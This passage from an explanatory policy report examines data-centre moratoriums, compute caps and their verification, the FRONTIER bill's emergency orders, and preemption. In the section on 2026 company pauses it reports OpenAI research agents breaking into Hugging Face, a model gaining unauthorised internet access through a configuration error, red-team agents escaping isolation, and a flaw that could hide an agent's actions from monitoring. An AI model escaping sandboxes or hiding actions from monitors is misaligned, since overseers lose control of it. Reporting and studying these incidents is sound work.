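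Advocates and industry disagree on how long a pause should last. *Bans and Moratoriums*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group that supports the pauses, recommends at least 180 days so that residents have time to learn about a project and respond. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, called New York's 12 months "far too long", according to WXXI News, and warned that companies would invest elsewhere.

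The length of New York's pause depends on an environmental study that has no deadline, so a slow agency could prolong the pause without anyone deciding to. In a separate proceeding, the state's Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference on connecting data centres to the grid by 31 December 2026 and publish a white paper by 12 February 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

### State plans for 2027

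A pause meant to allow time for rulemaking can end before the rules are ready, as could happen in New Mexico. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that a group of Democratic legislators has discussed an 18-month moratorium on new large data centres. Representative Kristina Ortez, who is drafting a separate bill on permanent rules, expects the rulemaking to take 18 to 24 months. If the moratorium and the rulemaking began on the same day, construction could resume up to six months before the rules were ready.

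Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to order a pause on her first day in office, until the state adopts "clear and transparent accountability measures". That would avoid the gap, but neither she nor her spokesperson has specified how long the pause would last or who would decide whether the measures were adequate. Ortez's bill would require the largest data centres to pay their own energy costs, use clean energy and disclose their water use. These duties could also apply to existing sites, which a pause on construction would not affect.

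Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, paused environmental permits for new and expanded data centres in October, after barring projects that involved state land, according to DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*. In December, her advisers recommended rules that could replace the pause. According to Baumhardt's *Oregon Governor's Advisers Recommend More Regulations, Smaller Tax Breaks For Data Centers*, the rules would require data centres to use 100% clean energy, be at least 1,500 feet from homes and schools, and avoid the best farmland. They would also halve the length of property-tax breaks. A Virginia senator has proposed a three-year statewide pause.

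In November, 18 Ohio communities voted on curbing or banning data centres, and all 18 approved. Governor-elect Amy Acton supports a conditional moratorium, which would apply if developers failed to meet requirements on matters such as utility costs, union labour and environmental standards. Most pauses are meant to give governments time to write such requirements, but under a conditional moratorium the state must write them first, and a developer that already met them could build immediately.

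### What the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill covers

The U.S. Senate bill defines an AI data centre as any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", whatever its size. The definition also includes any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its equipment with liquid.

The second test identifies AI sites by their equipment, so officials don't need to know what a company runs there. If a high-end AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 20 kilowatts can power 13 chips. A 30-megawatt data centre with ordinary air-cooled racks using 8 kilowatts each would not meet this test, so the pause would cover it only if it ran AI at scale. But the pause would cover a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting if it used more than 20 megawatts. The bill has no exemption for research,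 hospitals or the military.

The bill doesn't define "at scale". Dunmore's own server room, where a small model scores 4,000 applications, probably wouldn't qualify, but a 5-megawatt site that answered millions of chatbot queries might. A developer would need to know whether a site qualifies before building it, and the bill doesn't assign any agency to decide.

Larkfield couldn't avoid the 20-megawatt limit by building two 15-megawatt halls next to each other, because the bill combines adjacent sites with the same owner or operator. It also combines sites that are "otherwise connected". That could mean only a shared road or power line, but if it includes fibre-optic cables, almost all of a company's data centres would count as one site.

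Under the bill, construction and upgrades could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on unfinished sites. The bill doesn't define upgrading. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one presumably wouldn't count, while replacing 10,000 old chips with new ones presumably would. A statute could settle most cases by prohibiting any change that increases a site's computing capacity.

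Enforcement is the weakest part of the bill. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the department doesn't normally issue construction permits for data centres. The bill also sets no fine for violating the pause. The government could ask a court to stop construction, though the bill should expressly allow this.

The secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, covering its energy, water, noise, jobs and finances. Each report would have to include a certification that the site has used no federal, state or local subsidy. That certification would be false for many existing sites. Henry reports that Ohio alone gave almost $1.57 billion in sales-tax exemptions for data-centre equipment and construction materials last year, nearly 12 times what officials had expected.

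### The export ban

A national pause on its own would encourage companies to build abroad. The bill therefore requires the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of AI hardware to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American pause. The ban covers chips, servers and networking equipment for AI data centres or other large-scale AI use.

Those laws include government approval of AI products before release, policies to prevent job losses from AI, and a local right to reject data centres. No country has all of them. Even the EU doesn't require official approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Read literally, the ban would at first apply to every country, including close allies such as Japan and the United Kingdom.

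The export ban would make it much harder for Larkfield to move abroad, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips. But factories in Taiwan make many of those chips, so the ban's effect would depend on how far the Commerce Department applied American export rules to foreign-made goods. The ban wouldn't stop China from using chips designed and made there.

### An exit that depends on Congress

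The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that met every requirement on the bill's list and expressly ended the moratorium. Besides product review, the laws would have to ensure that AI's economic gains benefit workers, and that new data centres don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would also have to create union jobs and let affected communities reject a project.

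Some of these conditions are very hard to satisfy. A law can require companies to pay for new power lines, but no law can really ensure that a data centre never affects anyone's electricity bill. Because the moratorium ends only if a law expressly says so, builders wouldn't have to persuade a judge that each condition was met. But the pause would also stay in force if Congress passed every law on the list without ending it.

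The list would have political force but would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without passing any of the other laws. With or without those laws, ending the pause would normally require a majority in the House, 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and the president's signature. If 55 senators wanted to replace the pause with a strict safety law and 45 preferred to keep it, the 45 could keep it by blocking the new law.

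At present, companies that dislike regulation benefit when Congress does nothing, but under the moratorium they would lose money every month until Congress acted. That would give them a strong reason to accept a safety law, and would give anyone who wanted AI stopped altogether a reason to oppose one. Tying the moratorium to legislation makes sense for someone who thinks building more AI capacity is too dangerous without new laws, but is hard to justify if the main concern is electricity bills, which regulators can address separately.

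Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June 2026 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Both versions will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats will control the next Congress (Hindustan Times, *Trump signs bipartisan bill to speed up US energy and infrastructure projects*), which may improve a new bill's chances of a hearing. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, and he has repeatedly defended AI as critical to economic growth.

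### Amsterdam, Dublin and Singapore

Three cities paused data centres before the American debate began, and each later replaced its pause with rules.

Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new data centres in July 2019 because of pressure on land and the electricity grid. The pause lasted about a year. Amsterdam then limited growth to 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) up to 2030, confined new sites to designated areas and set a strict efficiency standard. The city has since tightened its policy again.

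The dispute also spread to Zeewolde, roughly 50 kilometres from Amsterdam, where Meta planned a campus of about 200 megawatts on farmland but abandoned it in 2022 after strong opposition. It isn't clear that Amsterdam's pause sent the project there, since Meta would have struggled to find enough land in the city anyway. The Dutch government responded with its own temporary halt on the largest sites, and later restricted them to two areas in the north of the country.

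In Dublin, the pause applied to grid connections. Ireland's energy regulator tightened the conditions for connecting data centres in November 2021, and the grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped offering new connections in the Dublin area. But companies with existing contracts could still build and use more power. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024.

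Some developers turned to the gas network and planned their own power plants, which eased the strain on the grid but made Ireland's climate targets harder to meet. In December 2025, the regulator replaced the pause with new requirements. New data centres must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. After a transition period, they must also cover at least 80% of their annual use with additional renewable power from Ireland.

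Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity, and lifted the pause in January 2022. It then made companies compete for a small amount of capacity. In 2023, it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators, chosen partly for energy efficiency and economic value. In 2024, it announced plans for at least 300 megawatts more, compared with about 1,400 megawatts already in the country.

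Much of the demand went across the border to Johor, Malaysia. Data-centre capacity there grew from almost nothing in 2021 to well over a gigawatt by 2024, counting planned and unfinished projects, according to DC Byte, a market research firm. Cheap land and power would have drawn some of this demand anyway. Johor later started rejecting applications over concerns about water and electricity.

These pauses all led to stricter rules on energy or land. They are weak evidence about slowing AI, because most of the period came before the generative AI boom and the facilities mainly served ordinary cloud computing. But they suggest that local limits move projects to the nearest place that will accept them. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives an American example of this, a project that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and uses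 it to argue for a national pause.

### Whether data centres raise household bills

A new data centre can make a household's electricity cheaper or more expensive, depending on what the utility has to build for it. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power lines and other fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so these costs come to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Larkfield's 100-megawatt site would add 876 million kilowatt-hours a year.

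- If the utility has spare capacity, the same $1 billion is spread over more electricity, and the cost falls to 9.2 cents.
- If it has to spend another $200 million a year on equipment and divides the cost equally per kilowatt-hour, the cost rises to 11 cents.

A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save about $80 in one case and pay about $100 more in the other.

This helps to explain why the studies disagree. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found in 2025 that states where electricity demand had grown fastest over the previous five years tended to have smaller price increases, or even falling prices after inflation. They studied average prices and all kinds of new demand, and many grids had spare capacity for much of that period.

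By contrast, the independent monitor of PJM, a grid that serves all or part of 13 states, found that data centres raised costs. PJM pays power plants in advance to be available at times of peak demand. The monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of these payments for 2025–26, more than 60% of the total. Utilities pass much of that on to households and businesses, including ones far from any data centre. The Cornell study suggests a similar effect on grids that were already stretched.

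In Virginia, which has more data-centre capacity than any other state, the legislature's research commission found in 2024 that data centres were paying their fair share of costs at the time. But it estimated that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill from the state's largest utility by 2040.

The evidence therefore supports concern about fast growth on crowded grids more than the claim that every data centre raises bills. A legislator worried about a particular area should ask the utility how much spare capacity the local grid has and who would pay for new lines.

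Congress passed a permitting law, signed by Trump on 3 December 2026, under which federal regulators will require new data centres to plan to pay for any increase in electricity demand or to build their own power supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* (2026), from the trade site Coin Insider, reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has 90 days, which would end on 3 March 2027, to revise its policy on transmission prices. A final rule could take another year. Customers that let the grid cut their supply at busy times would pay less for transmission.

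If Larkfield paid the extra $200 million itself, other customers would get the saving in the first case. This weakens any argument for a pause that rests only on bills, provided regulators calculate the costs properly. But even if Larkfield pays for power lines, its demand can still raise the wholesale price of electricity when power plants are scarce. Only more generation, or less use at busy times, would prevent that increase. The law also does little for neighbours worried about noise or water, and it speeds up construction by limiting who can challenge a project in court and for how long.

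### Whether a pause slows AI

A threshold that suits the electricity grid can be far too high to stop the training of a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used for training, can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in a common number format. Assume again that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, and that it achieves 40% of its peak speed:

- 50,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.5 = about 33,300 chips
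- 33,300 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 1.32 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (1.32 × 10^19) = 7.6 million seconds, or 88 days

Training would take 90 days at a 49-megawatt site, just below New York's threshold. Larkfield could therefore build a new data centre during the pause and train a model there that would make it a frontier developer under New York's disclosure law. At 20 megawatts, the legislature's threshold, the same training would take about 220 days. Chips that performed twice as many operations per watt would halve these times.

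The threshold makes the largest training runs harder. A run of 5 × 10^27 operations would take more than 12 years at a 49-megawatt site, but about seven months at a one-gigawatt site with the same chips. A company could get around this by building the large site in another state or by linking several smaller sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre.

Suppose a country has 20 gigawatts of AI data centres and, without a pause, would add 10 gigawatts a year. One state has 5% of the planned construction and pauses it for two years, which delays 1 gigawatt. If four-fifths of that moves to other states, the country has 39.8 gigawatts after two years instead of 40, a reduction of 0.5%. If the whole country pauses instead, it still has 20 gigawatts after two years, half of what it would have had.

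The national figure depends on the ban on upgrades. If companies could replace all their old chips with new ones that did twice as much computing per watt, those 20 gigawatts would do as much computing as 40 gigawatts of old ones. A ban on upgrades is therefore essential if the aim is to limit computing, but it makes little sense as a way to protect ratepayers, since a better chip can do more work with the same electricity.

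Even with that ban, AI would continue to improve. Developers could move chips from answering customers' queries to training, although they would lose revenue. Better methods would also let them do more with the same chips. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, after two years one chip could do training that would have needed nearly eight at the start. That rate might fall during a pause, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

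A national pause on data-centre construction that also covered upgrades would probably slow frontier AI substantially, and more so each year it lasted. State and local pauses have almost no effect on the pace of AI unless so many states adopt them that developers run out of alternatives. A legislator who mainly wants to stop dangerous models would do better to regulate training directly.

### Pauses and permanent rules

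Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold companies accountable. The libertarian Cato Institute calls a moratorium a "policy sledgehammer" that could hold back innovation and leave the questions about resources unresolved. In the left-wing magazine Jacobin, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) describes blocking data centres as a tempting shortcut and argues that the real challenge is democratic control over how AI develops.

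A pause doesn't itself create any oversight. If New York's pause ended with no new rules, the state would have delayed some data centres and changed little else.

Supporters reply that legislators need both time and pressure to act. Sanders's office describes his bill as a way to slow AI down and "give democracy a chance to catch up". New Mexico State Senator Carrie Hamblen told KRWG that data-centre companies are trying to get into communities before there are rules to follow. A pause removes the advantage of getting in early and gives companies that want to build a reason to help write the rules.

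There is some evidence that pausing data-centre construction leads to new rules. Dublin's and Singapore's pauses both ended with demanding standards, although Dublin's took four years. Oregon's experience is less clear, because the advisers who proposed its new rules had started work long before Governor Kotek stopped issuing permits. Congress changed how data centres pay for the grid without a national pause, though voters' anger and the many local moratoria may have influenced it. In all these cases the new rules covered energy, land or cost. None set safety standards for AI models, so there is little reason to expect a local construction pause to produce any.

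Pressure can also fade, or lead to weak rules. Representative Micaela Lara Cadena proposed New Mexico's moratorium when colleagues called it "dead on arrival". She now worries that House leaders who helped bring a huge data centre to the state are supporting the pause to dilute it. She also fears that legislators will lose interest now that the elections are over.

A statute could reduce both risks by setting default rules in advance. For example, it could pause large projects for 18 months. If the legislature hadn't adopted permanent rules by then, construction could resume only for data centres that pay all their grid costs, bring new power supply and publish their water use. Companies that thought the default too strict would still have a reason to negotiate, and residents would have some protection if the negotiations failed.

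## Pausing or capping AI development itself

None of the laws covered so far limits how large a model Larkfield may train. People who want such a limit have proposed four designs, which differ in what they stop and what must happen before development resumes.

A fixed-length pause is the easiest kind to draft. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop. No major developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Like the construction pause discussed in New Mexico, a fixed-length pause can expire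 before the rules are ready.

A ban on AI development can last until a condition is met. In October 2025, a public statement, since signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and "strong public buy-in". Anyone drafting such a law would have to decide who measures the consensus and how the public gives its consent. Because superintelligence doesn't yet exist, someone would also have to judge which of today's training runs lead towards it.

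A standing cap on training compute replaces that judgement with a numerical limit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It comes from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction.

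The FRONTIER bill takes the narrowest approach. It would let the Secretary of Commerce stop one dangerous model and leave all others alone.

| Design | Leading text | What stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of fixed length | Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Ban until a condition is met | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public support |
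| Standing cap | Scher and colleagues' draft, November 2025 | Training runs above 10^24 operations | No date; possibly decades |
| Power to stop one model | FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | Development, release or internal use of a named model | After 45 days, or after renewable periods of 90 days |

### Compute limits in the draft agreement

The draft agreement sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a model.
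- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations on further training of a model that already exists.
- A run of more than 10^22 operations needs approval in advance.

The main limit on training compute that Scher and colleagues propose is 1% of the threshold in American frontier laws. Larkfield's model used 300 times this limit, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times the limit. They chose a low number because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Companies could still run their existing models, so Dunmore could keep its hiring tool.

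To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to show officials its code and data. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to agree in writing. A Chinese official could therefore block a run at an American university, and an American official could do the same in China.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^22 operations could match today's 10^24 after a little over four years. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) instead proposes an international agency that could lower the cap as methods improve. Scher and colleagues reply that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become powerful enough to matter, and they don't think governments should monitor those. But a research ban is much harder to enforce than a ban on large training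 runs. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to learn what those people are working on.

The restrictions could end once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (making a model behave as people intend). Other possible conditions include strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring.

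### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER bill

The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". For example, if a licensed verifier reported that an unreleased model could attack power grids without human direction, the Secretary could issue a provisional order.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect on a preliminary determination. The Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. |
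| 11 March | Last day for Larkfield to ask for a hearing. |
| 10 April | If Larkfield asked on the last day, the Secretary must decide by now, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. |
| 15 April | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has issued a final order with written findings. |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April lapses unless the Secretary renews it on new findings. |

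A provisional order can end sooner, because it lasts no more than seven days after the hearing decision. Before a final order, Larkfield could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then overturn an arbitrary or unlawful final order.

The order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so Larkfield couldn't avoid it through distillation. The maximum penalty is $10 million per violation per day. For a company earning $47 billion a year, that is about 8% of daily revenue, which some companies might be willing to pay. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which is probably the stronger deterrent.

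The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk too broadly, as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", where a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. On a literal reading, the Secretary would only need to believe that a material risk of a disaster existed now, even if the disaster itself wasn't close. That could cover models already on sale. A drafter who wants an emergency power should require a finding that serious harm is likely to occur before ordinary regulation could prevent it.

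The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on this ground by any other means. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but a reluctant Secretary could leave a dangerous model running.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

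### Verifying a cap

A government will accept a cap only if it can check that others are obeying it. Checking is feasible in principle because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make.

Officials would first have to locate the chips. They could track new ones from the factory to the buyer. For chips already sold, they would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblower tips. Monitoring only new chips wouldn't be enough, because a developer could train a prohibited model on old ones.

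The United States tracks some exported chips, with mixed results. According to Lau and colleagues, officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, over suspected smuggling of restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist only in November 2026. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Members of Congress want the annual defence bill to include the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips.

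Next, owners would declare their large clusters. The draft agreement would allow clusters above 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, only in monitored facilities. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, a cluster at this limit would need about five years to reach the cap:

- 16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 = 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second
- 10^24 ÷ (6.3 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or 5 years

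A cheater could link 100 of these clusters and finish in about 18 days, if the link caused no delays. The draft would count linked clusters as one, but inspectors would still have to discover the link. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American companies to report only clusters with at least the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

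Inspectors would then visit the sites to count the chips and check how they are connected. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors already do similar work, so this step requires political agreement more than new technology.

Finally, they would have to check what the chips are doing. Larkfield's 60,000 chips could pass 10^24 operations in about nine hours, so inspectors would need to monitor the site continuously, not monthly, and tell training apart from ordinary use. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model generates many answers as it trains, and much of that work looks like answering customers. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips, but say remote checking is at an early stage and could probably be evaded if officials don't know where the chips are. They would start with inspectors who have constant physical access.

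| Step | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Export controls, company sales records, some location checks | A complete register, especially of chips already sold |
| Declare clusters | Developers' own records | A current duty to declare them, at home or by treaty |
| Inspect sites | Methods from arms control | A legal right to enter AI sites in other countries |
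| Check workloads | Operators' own logs and monitoring | A proven method that works against an operator who cheats |

A single country could begin with the first three steps at home. An international cap as low as 10^24 also depends on the last step, because a data centre that legally serves customers during the day can train a prohibited model at night.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own training in 2026, without any law requiring it.

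OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face. The company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason, early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

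In September, another research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, agents that OpenAI had instructed to attack its defences found unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed on 1 October.

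OpenAI announced this three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a review by METR and Redwood earlier in the year had found a weakness that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

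On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and was not responding to an incident. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security.

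| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face intrusion; Astra's cyber ability | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Resumed |
| OpenAI, September | A model's unauthorised internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Resumed without internet access |
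| Anthropic, November | None; a higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Continues until at least January |

Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow a process in which each model speeds up work on the next. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from competitors and investors.

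If Larkfield finished four frontier models a year, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for 56 days a year, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for 360. Even with the 90-day wait, Larkfield's engineers could keep using the previous model, so the rule would slow the research but not stop it.

### Whether companies will stop on their own

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is evidence that competition weakens such promises, because the company changed its policy before the pledge required a pause.

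The public argument then moved back towards slowing down. In July, employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve AI so that safety measures can keep up. According to the news agency ANI, he also proposed global cooperation and coordination between companies on the pace of progress, but the only step Anthropic took on its own was to commit to embedded evaluators. But in November he wrote that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

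Amodei's six-week pause in pretraining set Anthropic back relative to its competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the pause would use up half of it. Amodei has also said that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

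Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The best outside evidence is Anthropic's October filing to investors, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and in which a false statement would carry legal risk. The company also released new models on 9 November, so the pause didn't stop it from selling better products.

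These cases show that companies will stop for days or weeks when their own systems fail or when a delay would do them little harm. Each company decided what to stop and when it was safe to resume. None of the cases shows that a company would stay paused for a year while a competitor overtook it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei largely agrees that voluntary action is not enough, and says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

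OpenAI's leaders answered his November essay by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI could become. This would be a cap on capability, which nobody can apply reliably before training. Capability thresholds in disclosure laws have the same drawback.

### Arguments for and against stopping

The main argument for a pause is that safety research needs time. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. OpenAI found and closed real escape routes in its 11 days, which supports a modest version of the argument. But this is little evidence about alignment, which is a research problem with no list of faults to repair. Critics argue that researchers learn most about safety by studying the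 newest models, so a pause could slow safety work too. The best reply is that researchers still don't fully understand the models they already have, and the draft agreement would let them keep studying those.

Another objection is that less careful developers will catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so they want a halt that covers every country. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week pause would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of it. The United States could therefore pause briefly and stay ahead, but a long pause needs an agreement with China.

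The size of the American lead over China also depends on chip exports. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. A government that allows these sales can't convincingly argue that a pause would be too dangerous because it might let a rival catch up.

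A pause on training alone could also let unused hardware build up. Suppose Larkfield's largest training run would normally grow fourfold a year. If it kept buying chips during a two-year pause, its next run could be 16 times as large as its last. If methods also improved threefold a year, that run would be equivalent to one 144 times as large as the last using the old methods. Larkfield would end up roughly where it would have been without the pause, but in one jump, with no intermediate models to reveal new dangers.

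A legislature could prevent most of this by lifting the cap gradually. If it let the maximum size of a training run double every six months, Larkfield would need two years to reach the 16-fold increase. Pausing data-centre construction at the same time would limit the hardware. Larkfield might also buy fewer chips if it couldn't train new models on them. No pause has yet lasted long enough to test how large the jump would be.

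Enforcement would give a few officials great power. The draft agreement puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, and gives them detailed knowledge of other countries' AI projects. Under the FRONTIER bill, one Cabinet member could shut down a company's main product for weeks before any court could review the evidence. The bill also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so the government's own lawful use of a model couldn't be grounds for an emergency order.

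Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Scher and colleagues expect that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. This reply is strong only if one thinks superintelligence is near. Either way, the safeguards in the FRONTIER bill are worth copying. Orders expire, the Secretary must give written reasons for a final order, and Congress receives a copy of every order within three days.

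Finally, a pause would delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If more advanced AI would save 100,000 lives a year, a one-year pause would break even if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed a billion people by 0.01 percentage points. People who expect a pause to reduce that chance by a full point will think it clearly worthwhile, while those who expect it to hand the lead to a reckless developer will think it both costs lives and increases the risk. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a pause would work rather than how to value the benefits.

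The draft agreement would let officials authorise larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. This exemption would preserve many of AI's benefits if specialised models can deliver them, but not if the cures Amodei hopes for depend on more capable general-purpose models.

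## Federal preemption and constitutional limits

Congress can override even a well-drafted state disclosure law, civil-rights law or moratorium, and a court can strike one down as unconstitutional. State AI laws have faced both threats since 2025, but by December 2026 Congress had not passed a general statute overriding them.

### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly bars states from regulating a subject. Implied preemption occurs when Congress has enacted no explicit bar, but the state law is incompatible with federal law.

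Conflict preemption and field preemption are both kinds of implied preemption. Conflict preemption would apply if a federal statute required Larkfield to keep its incident reports secret and New York required it to publish them. Larkfield couldn't obey both, so the federal statute would override New York's rule. A state law can also conflict with a federal statute by obstructing its purpose, though this is easier to allege than to prove. Field preemption occurs when Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state regulation.

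The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, argued that a federal act could occupy the whole field of AI regulation by having agencies develop voluntary best practices. This argument seems weak because courts usually find field preemption where federal rules are extensive and binding, as in nuclear safety, and voluntary practices leave most of a subject unregulated.

An executive order can't void a state statute, because it directs federal agencies, not state legislatures. The president can order the Justice Department to sue California, but the department must persuade a judge that the state's law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an act of Congress. A federal agency's regulation can override state law only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject.

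### From the Senate vote to the FRONTIER bill

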